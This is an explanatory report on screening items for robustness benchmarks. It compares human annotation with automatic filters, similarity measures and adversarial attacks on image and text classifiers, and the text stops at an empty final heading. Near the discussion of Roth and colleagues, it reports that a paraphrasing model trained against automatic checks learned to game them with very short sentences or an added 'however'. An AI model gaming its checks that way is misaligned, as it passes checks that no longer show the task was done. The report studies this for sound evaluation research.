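# Human annotation versus automatic filtering when building robustness benchmarks

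## What a robustness benchmark measures and why its items are screened

A robustness benchmark is a set of test items used to check whether a machine-learning model still gives the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, an image classifier should still recognize a dog when snow is falling or the picture is slightly blurred. Researchers score the model on both ordinary and changed inputs, and treat the gap between the scores as a sign of how well the model would perform outside the laboratory. Language models can be tested in the same way, for instance by rewording a question, but most of the evidence on how to choose the items comes from image classification.

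An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. A test set is a collection of pictures kept out of training, each with a label, the class its builders recorded as correct. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier's answer matches the label. Much of the field uses ImageNet, a collection of web photographs whose most-used test set has 50,000 pictures in 1,000 classes.

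The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the changed ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to obtain 10,000 new photographs (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). ResNet-152, a widely used classifier, was right on 78.3% of the old photographs and 67.0% of the new ones, a drop of 11.3 percentage points.

A high score on changed items does not by itself show that a model is robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the original pictures to 75% on the changed ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher on the changed pictures, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14.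 They also propose a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the changed items minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the originals, given the trend among ordinary models. The drop in accuracy and effective robustness are both calculated from accuracy on the changed items, so any fault in those items affects both.

### Where the changed items come from

Natural variation is the most direct source. Builders take pictures that differ from the originals as real pictures differ from one another. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, and *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) used neighbouring frames of a video. These pictures are attractive because they are unmodified, but builders do not control how much they differ from the originals. If the camera swings round between two frames, the second may show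 a different scene.

Synthetic corruption gives the builder that control. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity each. The method scales to any number of pictures and reuses their existing labels. They note that a corruption can be benign or destructive depending on its severity, and that fog hides an object's class more often than a change of brightness does. However, Taori and colleagues scored 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones.

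More recently, builders have turned to generated images. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave a text-to-image model prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", pairing 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) added small trained components to such a model so that they could gradually increase effects such as snow or cartoon style. Generation offers a range of scenes that no photographer could supply on demand. Some builders instead render scenes from three-dimensional models, but they need a model of every object. Generators, however, sometimes fail to draw the object in the prompt. For example, too much cartoon style can make a saxophone unrecognisable.

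In all of these cases the label rests on an assumption. A corrupted picture keeps the label of the original, a generated picture is labeled with its prompt, and a collected photograph is often first labeled with the search term that found it. A person or an automatic filter still has to confirm that the picture matches its label.

### When a failure counts against the model

People who use a robustness benchmark implicitly claim that when a model gets an item wrong, the fault lies in the model and not in the item. Taori and colleagues concentrate on test sets that people have reviewed for correct labels, because only on such sets should an ideally robust classifier show no substantial gap between original and changed items. They can also point to an experiment in which people scored about as well on the new photographs of Recht and colleagues as on the original ImageNet pictures. If people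 had found the new set much harder, the difficulty of the items would have explained part of the models' drop in accuracy.

An item supports the claim only if it is valid, meaning that its label is correct and it differs from the original in a way the builders mean to test. A photograph of a suspension bridge labeled "pier" is invalid because the label is wrong, and a video frame in which the dog has run out of view is invalid because the dog's absence is not a change the builders mean to test.

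*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity, a term from psychology, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. This report uses "benchmark validity" in the same sense. A benchmark can have a tidy procedure and thousands of items and still have low validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. They recommend verifying the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets.

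Suppose a benchmark's candidate pool, meaning all the items its builders collected or generated before discarding any, holds 1,000 items, of which 200 are invalid. A model gives the recorded answer on 80% of the valid items and on 10% of the invalid ones, where it matches the label only by luck or by making the same mistake that produced the label. It then scores 640 + 20 = 660 out of 1,000, or 66%. If the builders remove exactly the 200 invalid items, it scores 640 out of 800, or 80%.

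If the model scores 85% on the original pictures, its accuracy drops by 5 points on the valid items alone and by 19 points on the unscreened pool. The 14-point difference comes from the invalid items, not from a lack of robustness in the model.

In general, let *q* be the invalid share of the pool, *a* the model's accuracy on valid items and *b* its accuracy on invalid ones. The unscreened score is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*, which is lower than the true score *a* by *q*(*a* − *b*). With the numbers above, that is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Because *a* and *b* vary between models, the shortfall does too, so an unscreened benchmark can distort comparisons between models as well as their scores.

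Both the 20% and the distortion are plausible. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors judged whether generated pictures of handwritten digits that had flipped a classifier's prediction were still valid examples of their class. Even at the best generator setting, 80% passed, so one in five apparent failures came from an invalid picture.

ImageNet itself has this problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 test pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the pictures contained no ImageNet class at all. On the remaining pictures, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scores 72.5% with the old labels and 77.6% with the new ones. EVA-02, a specialised vision model, stays at about 91% with both, so the gap shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7. Some of GPT-5.4's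 gain comes from more lenient scoring, because the new labels accept any of several objects in a crowded picture. But EVA-02 is scored just as leniently. A likely reason that only GPT-5.4 gains is that a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels has also learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits, which gives it a higher *b* in the formula.

Robustness sets have these faults too. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C reuse ImageNet's pictures and so inherit their wrong labels. For six test sets with other pictures, Volkov and colleagues estimate error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's, using pictures on which two strong models agree with each other. That estimate assumes the two models are as reliable on the harder pictures as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic for sets that people built to mislead models.

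### The two screening errors

Screening can go wrong by keeping an invalid item or by discarding a valid one. Keeping invalid items usually lowers the score, as in the example. Discarding a valid item is called a false rejection, and its effect on the score depends on which items are discarded. If the builders discard 100 of the 800 valid items at random, the model should still score about 80%, with slightly more statistical noise. If all 100 come from the 160 items that the model gets wrong, the model scores 640 out of 700, or 91%, and looks far more robust than it is.

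Screening is most likely to remove difficult pictures, because the label of a picture that is hard to recognise is also hard to confirm. Which pictures are kept has a large effect on measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures in their candidate pool.

A stricter screen normally catches more invalid items but also rejects more valid ones. Dünkel and colleagues measured both effects on generated pictures that people had labelled. A screen based on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, removed 90% of the invalid pictures but also 36% of the valid ones. Their own screen, which combines several such measures, removed 88% of the invalid pictures and 12% of the valid ones. Applied to the pool of 1,000, the CLIP screen would leave 20 invalid items and reject 288 valid ones,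 while the combined screen would leave 24 and reject 96. The CLIP screen would look slightly better if judged only by the invalid items that remain.

### People or a filter model

The builders can have people do the screening, or they can use a filter model, a model whose output decides which candidates stay in the benchmark. (The evaluated model is the one that researchers later score on the finished set.)

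The argument for using human annotators is that human judgment sets the standard for the test. A change "should not matter" if it would not change a sensible person's answer, and the obvious way to find out is to ask people. But human annotation is slow and costs money. Zhang and colleagues used 679 crowd workers on 1,540 labelling tasks for a benchmark of 4,835 pictures. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures, which is too many for most research groups to review by hand. They had 14 graduate students label about 2,700 and used those labels to choose an automatic filter, which screened the rest.

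A filter model costs little to run, and it applies one rule to the whole pool, which other researchers can rerun. But it may share the weaknesses the benchmark is meant to test. One of the generated pictures in ImageNet-D shows a bench in a swimming pool, and CLIP classifies the bench as swimming trunks. A builder who used CLIP to check labels might well discard that picture as "not a bench". The benchmark would then lose an item that exposes a model's reliance on background, and other models with the same weakness would score higher.

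This is why Shankar and colleagues gave the job to human experts, and why Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter for their benchmark of ImageNet classifiers. The filter is only a partial precaution, because it uses CLIP and another vision model, DINOv2, and the benchmark also evaluates versions of both.

Besides removing invalid items, benchmark builders use filter models to make a test harder. A cleaning filter discards the items that the model flags as doubtful, whereas an adversarial filter keeps only the items that the model gets wrong. Builders can therefore take the same disagreement between model and label as evidence that an item is invalid when they are cleaning, or that it is difficult when they are filtering adversarially.

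The pool of 1,000 shows what each does in the extreme case where the filter model and the evaluated model are the same:

| Screening | Valid items kept | Invalid items kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 66% |
| Perfect | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Cleaning filter (keeps what the model gets right) | 640 | 20 | 100% |
| Adversarial filter (keeps what the model gets wrong) | 160 | 180 | 0% |

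The cleaning filter leaves few invalid items, but the resulting score of 100% is not a useful measure of the model's accuracy, because the model scores only 80% on all valid items. The 20-point difference is the filtering bias. Benchmark builders seldom score a model on a set that it filtered alone, so the bias in practice is smaller and depends on how much the mistakes of the filtering model and the scored model overlap.

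After adversarial filtering, more than half of the remaining items are invalid, although only a fifth of the original pool was. Real data can show a similar pattern. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 61% of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers get wrong were mislabeled, against 11.1% of all the pictures. Guo compares such strict filters to label-error detectors whose output the builder keeps instead of discarding.

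Adversarial filtering is still useful. CLIP was right on about 94% or more of the unfiltered pictures behind ImageNet-D, and a test that easy leaves little room to tell good models apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only pictures that four models had failed, then had people check that each remaining picture showed the object in its label. The human check is necessary because a model can fail either when the picture is hard or when the label is wrong, and filtering by model errors doesn't distinguish the two.

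## Deciding when a changed input is still a fair test

Anyone who screens candidates needs to ask about three conditions separately, because a candidate often meets some but not others. Asking only "Is this still a fair item?" is too vague. The label must still be correct. The two versions may also need perceptual similarity, meaning that people judge them to look essentially the same. Finally, the item may have to be natural, meaning that a camera could have taken the picture, or that a person could have written the sentence and a reader can follow it.

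Every benchmark needs correct labels, but the need for similarity and naturalness depends on what the builders want to claim. The new photographs of Recht and colleagues don't need to resemble particular ImageNet pictures, because the claim is about accuracy on photographs of the same kind. A benchmark of neighbouring video frames does need similarity, because it is meant to show that a model changes its answer when a person would see no reason to. Naturalness matters when builders claim that models will encounter such inputs in use. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, give the example of a fake news story reworded to evade a detector. If the rewording fills the story with nonsense names, it poses no threat because readers will not believe the story.

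### Items that meet one condition and fail another

Many examples come from adversarial attacks, which are procedures that search for a change that makes a particular model fail. An adversarial filter only selects among items that already exist. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attacks to standard language tasks. In one item, a negative film review, the attack changed "far less funny" to "far smaller funny". Only one word is different, and a reader can still tell that the critic disliked the film, but nobody would write the sentence.

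In another of their items, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The original questions were about learning MMA at age 26 and at age 24, so the label was "not equivalent". The attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" and left the label unchanged. The new question is short and readable, but it seems to mean the same thing as the second one, so a model that answers "equivalent" is marked wrong.

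A label can also remain correct after a drastic change to the image. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes and asked six people to name the class. The participants' average accuracy stayed above 93% even under the most opaque pattern, while most of the models tested became much less accurate, often starting with the faintest pattern. The masked pictures are a fair test of recognition, even though they are obviously altered, because people could still identify the class.

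| Changed item | Label holds | Change small to a person | Natural or readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph under a heavy geometric pattern | Yes | No | No |
| "Far less funny" becomes "far smaller funny" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A question about age 26 becomes one about age 24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| New photograph of the same kind of object | Yes | No | Yes |
| Next video frame, after the camera has swung away | No | No | Yes |

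A builder who confirms only one column can therefore learn little about the others. This matters most for automatic checks, because nearly all of them measure how much an item has changed, and builders then take a small change as evidence that the label is still correct.

### Pixel distance and closeness in time

A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The fastest way to compare two pictures is to subtract these numbers and take the largest difference. Researchers who study attacks on images commonly limit this difference to 8 or 16 so that the change is hard to see.

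Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, measured the same quantity between real video frames. They chose 56,209 anchor frames from YouTube videos, each to be compared with the five frames before it and the five after, at 15 frames per second. In a sample of 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest difference averaged 213 out of a possible 255, and only 1.6% of the pairs fell within the bound of 16. Among pairs where a model got the anchor right and its neighbour wrong, under 0.01% fell within the bound.

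The numbers are so large because a single pixel can set the maximum. If the edge between a dog's black collar and its white fur moves by one pixel, some values jump from near 0 to near 255, but a viewer notices nothing. A builder who used the bound of 16 as a filter would discard almost every failure found in the videos.

Adding up the pixel differences over the whole picture, instead of taking the largest, creates the opposite problem. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a picture changes its pixel values only slightly, but people see a large change. A test based on pixel distance can therefore accept pairs that look different, as well as reject pairs that look the same.

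Gu and colleagues relied on closeness in time instead. They cut the videos into continuous shots of a single object and assumed that frames a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same thing. That is usually reasonable, but not when the object or camera moves fast. Their most distant neighbouring frames are a third of a second from the anchor frame, long enough for an object that crosses the picture in half a second to move two-thirds of the way across. A quick turn of the camera shifts everything in view in the same way.

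Gu and colleagues give each neighbouring frame the anchor frame's label and describe no human check of the pairs, so one of their results has two possible explanations. They define robustness as the share of neighbouring frames that a model gets right, counting only cases where it was right on the anchor, and they found that this share falls as the frames get further apart in time. They attribute the fall to more distant frames looking less alike. But the share would also fall if the object has left the picture in more of the distant frames. Shankar and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their own video benchmark by having people compare the frames.

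### Learned similarity measures

A better automatic measure would penalize a blur but not a shifted edge. Older measures, such as SSIM, compare the structure of two pictures with hand-designed formulas. Newer ones use the internal activations of neural networks. The best known is LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced.

A network trained to classify pictures turns each picture into a series of intermediate numerical descriptions, called features, before it gives an answer. To compute LPIPS, one runs both pictures through such a network and looks at several of its layers. At each position in a layer, each picture has a list of numbers. The procedure scales each list to length one, subtracts one list from the other, multiplies every entry by a weight, then squares the results and adds them up. Finally it averages over the positions in a layer and sums over the layers:

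*d* = Σ(layers) mean(positions) ‖*w* ⊙ (*y* − *y*₀)‖²

Here *y* and *y*₀ are the scaled lists for the two pictures, *w* holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A distance of zero means the network's features are the same for both pictures.

The weights come from human judgments. Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. They then adjusted only the weights to match the answers, keeping the network fixed. Even without this adjustment, the features of three classifiers agreed with people's choices between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance. Guessing would give 50%, and one person agreed with another only 73.9% of the time. The classifiers' improvement over guessing was therefore roughly three-quarters of a second person's, and pixel distance's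 was a little over half.

Benchmark builders usually need to know whether two pictures look the same at all. Zhang, Isola and colleagues tested this too, showing each patch for one second, and the measures that did well on their first test also did well here. The test included pairs of identical patches. Based on the published counts, people called at least 12% of these pairs different, so some disagreement between a measure and a person comes from the person's inconsistency.

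The patches in these experiments were only 64 pixels square, a size the researchers chose so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than what the picture showed. A low LPIPS distance is therefore weak evidence that an object is still in view.

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues developed a measure of how similar whole pictures are. They generated sets of three images that differ in pose, perspective, colour or the number of objects, and asked people which of two was more like the third. The measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole picture. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), DreamSim draws on embeddings from several models, tuned on about 20,000 of these human-judged sets. The distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point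 the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Builders can apply the same formula to untuned embeddings from CLIP or from DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. An MIT thesis on the DreamSim measure, *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, reports that DreamSim outperformed earlier learned measures and recent large vision models at retrieving and reconstructing images. The thesis also found that DreamSim depends heavily on foreground objects and meaning, and somewhat on colour and layout. This makes it better suited than LPIPS to detecting that the dog is gone.

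#### Shared blind spots and thresholds

A similarity measure built from a classifier's features can share the weaknesses of the evaluated models, as CLIP can when it is used to check labels. If a slight shift in lighting changes those features a lot, the measure will assign a large distance to two frames that look the same to people, and the builder will discard a pair that the benchmark should contain.

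*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) shows how far a network's features can depart from human vision. Participants saw pictures constructed so that a given classifier represents them in nearly the same way as some original, and picked which of two pictures each constructed one resembled. For one version of ResNet18, they chose the matching original only 0.17% of the time. A similarity measure built on that network's features would rate the constructed pictures as nearly identical to their originals.

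In the same experiment, however, LPIPS used in place of people ranked the five classifiers tested on small images in the same order as people did, and it gave the bad ResNet18 a score of 0%. LPIPS uses a different network, so it did not share that blind spot. The risk therefore depends on how closely the measure's network is related to the models under test, and a builder can reduce it by choosing an unrelated network.

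The absolute scores were much less reliable than the ranking. For the classifier VGG16, people matched 38.83% of the pictures correctly and LPIPS matched 4.00%. For another classifier, the LPIPS score varied widely depending on which network LPIPS used. A filter has to accept or reject each pair, so it needs an absolute threshold. A benchmark builder therefore cannot reuse a cut-off from another study and has to set one using human answers on the pool being filtered.

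The evidence conflicts on whether better networks match human similarity judgments more closely. Zhang, Isola and colleagues found that networks with better features for recognising objects tended to do so. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, collected judgments on ImageNet pictures and found that models with higher benchmark scores did not match people better. The results may differ because Zhang, Isola and colleagues studied small patches, while Roads and Love studied the meaning of whole pictures. Benchmark builders mostly work with whole pictures, so Roads and Love's finding is more relevant to them.

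A single similarity score also doesn't show in what respect two pictures are alike. A red circle matches a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape, so either could reasonably be called more similar to it. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) therefore asks people to compare pictures in a stated respect, such as lighting, pose or background. It has them pick the odd one out because people find it hard to score pairs consistently. Benchmark builders can do the same. A benchmark of lighting changes needs pairs that match in everything except lighting, and a general similarity score will penalise the change being tested.

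### Reworded text

The size of a change is easier to count in text but less informative, because replacing one word out of fifty can reverse the meaning of a review. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this with nine word-replacement attacks on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They asked 378 adults to label the texts and to say whether a computer had altered them.

| Texts | Share given the original label | Share suspected of alteration |
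|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All attacked texts | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% |

The share of correct labels differs significantly from that for the unaltered texts in the first five attacks, but not in the last four. The 55.4% for BAE and CLARE is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Over all nine attacks, people disagreed with the recorded label on 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the disagreement.

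The attacks rank differently on label preservation and suspicion. BAE invalidated the label most often but raised less suspicion than seven of the other attacks. Kuleshov's texts kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones, but people found nearly two-thirds of them suspicious. A reviewer who discards whatever reads strangely would therefore keep many mislabelled BAE texts and lose many valid Kuleshov texts.

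The study also tested two common automatic checks. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the original label, though texts with more changes seemed less natural and clear. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the attacked texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that neither grammar tools nor other automatic checks can replace human validation. Their texts were all short English reviews, so the exact rates may not apply to other tasks.

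Changes made by people do not always produce valid items either. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) told crowd workers to fool a classifier by swapping words in a film review while preserving its meaning. Other people then rated the edited reviews. Only 58% of those that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that did not fool it. Changing the correct answer is the easiest way to change a good classifier's answer, and workers under pressure to succeed seem to have done so.

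The corresponding figure was 93% for the TextFooler attack and 82% for BAE, far above the 55.4% that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured. Part of the gap is probably because Mozes and colleagues averaged several people's ratings for each text, which evens out individual mistakes, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues counted single answers. A validity rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many people judged each item.

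#### What people rejected in Adversarial GLUE

Wang and colleagues state that about 90% of the attacked texts they generated were invalid or ambiguous. This warning is useful, but most of those texts never reached a human reader. The pipeline first discarded texts that did not fool all three of the models used to generate them, although a text can be valid without fooling all three. It then discarded texts with more than 15% of their words changed.

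The published rejection rates at each stage allow a better estimate. For attacks on single words in film reviews, two rounds of automatic filtering, including one meant to preserve meaning, removed 77.6% of the texts. People judged the remaining 22.4% and rejected 53% of them, or 12.0% of the original total. For the other four tasks, people rejected 58% to 71% of the texts that passed the automatic filters.

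Wang and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each text and kept it if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. This rule checks the label and does not require natural writing, and they deliberately kept texts with typing errors that readers could still understand. Misspellings are more conspicuous than swapped words but less often make the label wrong or unclear. Among the film reviews they judged, workers rejected only about 22% of those altered by an attack based on typing errors, compared with 65% for an attack that swaps words using a dictionary of meanings.

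Some of the rejected texts were probably valid. On unattacked examples of one harder task, the workers were right 80.4% of the time. If five workers made mistakes independently, at least four would be right on about 75% of the items, so the rule would discard about a quarter of a valid set. Real workers tend to get the same items wrong, which makes the loss smaller but concentrates it among the difficult items.

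Wang and colleagues also added 1,013 texts, a fifth of the test set, without this review. These texts had a distracting web address or a phrase such as "and true is true" attached, and Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition. That is plausible for a random web address, but it is still an assumption about readers.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) automated the checks for all three conditions in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They trained a model to paraphrase sentences so that a classifier would fail. One model checked that the paraphrase did not contradict the original, another that the two had similar embeddings, and a third that the paraphrase was acceptable English. The paraphrasing model learned ways around these checks, such as writing very short sentences or adding "however" at the end, and the researchers had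 to add rules against them. One paraphrase that passed all the checks changed a company's earlier sales from "EUR 59.9 million" to "EUR 59". Such checks are useful for discarding obvious failures, but the more an attack is optimised against them, the less reliably they show that a changed input is still a fair test.

### How well people do on attacked and corrupted pictures

Human accuracy on the changed items is the highest score we can fairly expect from a model. If people can name the object in only 90% of the pictures, a model that recognizes objects as well as people do will score about 90%, and the missing 10 points don't show that it lacks robustness.

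*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates this ceiling for a heavily used benchmark, in which an attack may change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 in the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, tiny photographs in ten classes. The best model in the study classified 73.71% of the attacked pictures correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the other 2,629. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

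By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid, even though the attack had stayed within its tight pixel limit. In some, the object was unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had added something that looked like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. If people labelled correctly every picture the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

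Removing the 727 pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is somewhat generous, because the raters examined only the model's failures, and discarding failures can only raise a score. All three human raters were also members of the team. Even so, the study found hundreds of pictures that no model should have to get right, on a benchmark whose pixel limit was supposed to rule them out. The attack also tailors its pictures to the model under attack, so the highest achievable score would be different for another model.

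The ceiling seems to be much less of a problem for naturally collected pictures. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10 and tested people on the 5% of old and new pictures that were hardest for models. Average human accuracy on the two sets differed by 0.8 points, so the new pictures were no harder for people to recognise.

Corruptions such as blur and noise fall in between, and how much distortion is fair depends on the type. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), 15 people classified pictures at increasing levels of distortion. They beat the networks of the time, but their accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. A builder therefore cannot use a model's accuracy to decide where a corruption becomes unfair, because the model may fail at noise levels that people handle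 easily and still classify pictures that are too blurred for people to recognize.

#### Severity in recent corruption benchmarks

Recent benchmarks test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on the same kinds of corruption. For *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) used 49 kinds of change, most of them at three levels of severity, for a total of 133 settings. They set the levels so that each looked worse than the one before. The largest drop in model accuracy they report is 34 points, from resampling the picture at high severity, but their main results don't include human accuracy at any level.

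Saxena and colleagues address the suspicion that the models fail because the pictures are ruined. A mild glass-blur effect lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered them by only 1.6, so how damaged a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much a model's score will drop. This is good evidence that some of the failures come from the models rather than from ruined pictures. It does not extend to the most severe resampling, where the drops are largest and a person might struggle too.

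Some of the mildest-looking changes can make the recorded answer wrong. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. The benchmark keeps the original questions and answers, but mirroring the picture changes the correct answer to a question about what is to the left of the car, and inverting the colours changes the answer to one about the colour of a coat. A reviewer would need to read each question alongside the changed picture to know how much of these drops comes from model errors rather than wrong recorded answers.

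*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines 849 questions with 19 corruptions at five severities to make 80,655 items. Its measures compare each model's answers on the clean and corrupted versions of a picture. This comparison shows that an answer changed, but a person shown the corrupted picture might also have changed their answer.

*SwordBench* (2026) is more cautious and leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C, on the grounds that the corruption often hides the object. CLIP's accuracy fell most at that level, so the largest drops in such benchmarks are also the ones that most need a human check. *DistortBench* (2026) reports human accuracy by severity, from three annotators on 256 pictures, but their task was to name the distortion. Someone can recognise a heavy blur without being able to tell what is behind it, so these figures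 don't show whether the object is still recognisable.

The missing check does not have to take much work, because a builder can test a sample at each severity level. Zimmerli and colleagues used six people and 25 pictures at each level to establish that their masked pictures were still recognisable.

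## Running a human review: the video-frame benchmarks

Shankar and colleagues published their human review procedure, the number of candidates it removed, and a model's scores with and without the review. They built two benchmarks, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, from existing video collections. Together, the benchmarks hold 57,897 images in 3,139 sets. Each set consists of an anchor frame and the neighbouring frames that passed a review of both labels and perceptual similarity.

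### From videos to candidate pairs

ImageNet-Vid-Robust comes from the 1,314 validation videos of ImageNet-Vid, a collection with every frame labeled for 30 broad object classes. YTBB-Robust comes from YouTube-BB, which has 22 classes and clips of about 19 seconds. Nearly all of these classes are broader versions of ImageNet's, so Shankar and colleagues could map an ordinary ImageNet classifier's predictions to them, counting any breed of dog as "dog".

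They picked one frame at random from each video as the anchor and took up to ten frames on either side as candidates. For the YouTube videos, they reused some of the anchor frames of Gu and colleagues. Most of the ImageNet-Vid videos run at 25 to 30 frames per second, so the furthest candidate is usually 0.3 to 0.4 seconds from its anchor. At the slowest rate in the collection, 9 frames per second, it is more than a second away.

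### How the annotators reviewed the pairs

Four expert annotators did the review. For the YouTube frames, they first added missing labels to the anchor frames, because YouTube-BB records only one object per frame. Without these labels, a model that named a second animal in the frame would be marked wrong. YouTube-BB also labels only one frame per second, so the annotators copied each anchor frame's labels to its unlabelled neighbours and checked them in the next step.

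An annotator then looked at each anchor frame beside one of its neighbours and judged whether the pair had the right label and whether the two frames were similar. Annotators had to reject a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, and record which of these applied, or "other". They also had to reject a pair if a distinctive feature of the object, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of the frames. If they could not decide on the label, they could mark the pair "unsure".

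Annotators saw only one pair of frames at a time, the anchor and one neighbour. People can miss large changes when they look at a video or a group of frames, an effect psychologists call change blindness. Suppose a camera pans slowly away from a dog. Each frame looks almost the same as the one before, so a reviewer who steps through them might accept them all, even though the tenth looks quite different from the anchor. Comparing every neighbour with the anchor makes that mistake less likely.

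After working alone, the annotators jointly reviewed every pair that one of them had marked as dissimilar, wrongly labelled or uncertain. They counted a frame as similar only if at least three of the four agreed.

The joint review protects against false rejections, because one strict annotator cannot remove a pair alone. It does not catch pairs that an annotator wrongly accepted. The annotators made 71,660 individual reviews, the same as the number of candidate pairs, so each pair had a single first reviewer, and nobody rechecked the pairs that reviewer accepted. Shankar and colleagues do not report how often reviewers wrongly accepted a pair. They could have estimated this by giving a random sample of accepted pairs to a second annotator.

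The reasons for rejection also narrow what the benchmarks measure. Sudden movement and motion blur are common in real video, so failing on them is a practical problem, but these benchmarks mostly leave such frames out because a person would notice the change. Their scores therefore reflect how models handle steadier video, and are a weaker guide to performance on footage from a moving car.

### How many candidates survived

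| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor frames reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchor frames accepted | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Accepted anchors with corrected labels | Step not needed | 834 (41%) |
| Pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Pairs accepted | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |

The one-in-five rejection rate in the last row overstates how often a neighbouring frame looks different from its anchor, because rejecting an anchor also removes all its neighbours. The 205 rejected anchors from ImageNet-Vid had about 20 neighbours each, which accounts for roughly 4,060 of the 4,959 rejected pairs. Annotators rejected the other 900 or so individually, about 4% of the pairs around accepted anchors. The same calculation gives about 2% for YTBB-Robust. Annotators may have rejected some anchors because the camera or object was moving fast, so these figures are low estimates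 of how often frames close in time look different.

Annotators corrected the labels on 41% of the YouTube anchor frames, mostly because the labels were incomplete rather than wrong. They added an average of half a label per anchor frame, and Shankar and colleagues accept any listed object as a correct answer. But if a model predicts an object that is in the frame and missing from the list, its answer is marked wrong, just as it could be with a wrong label.

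### Scoring by the worst frame

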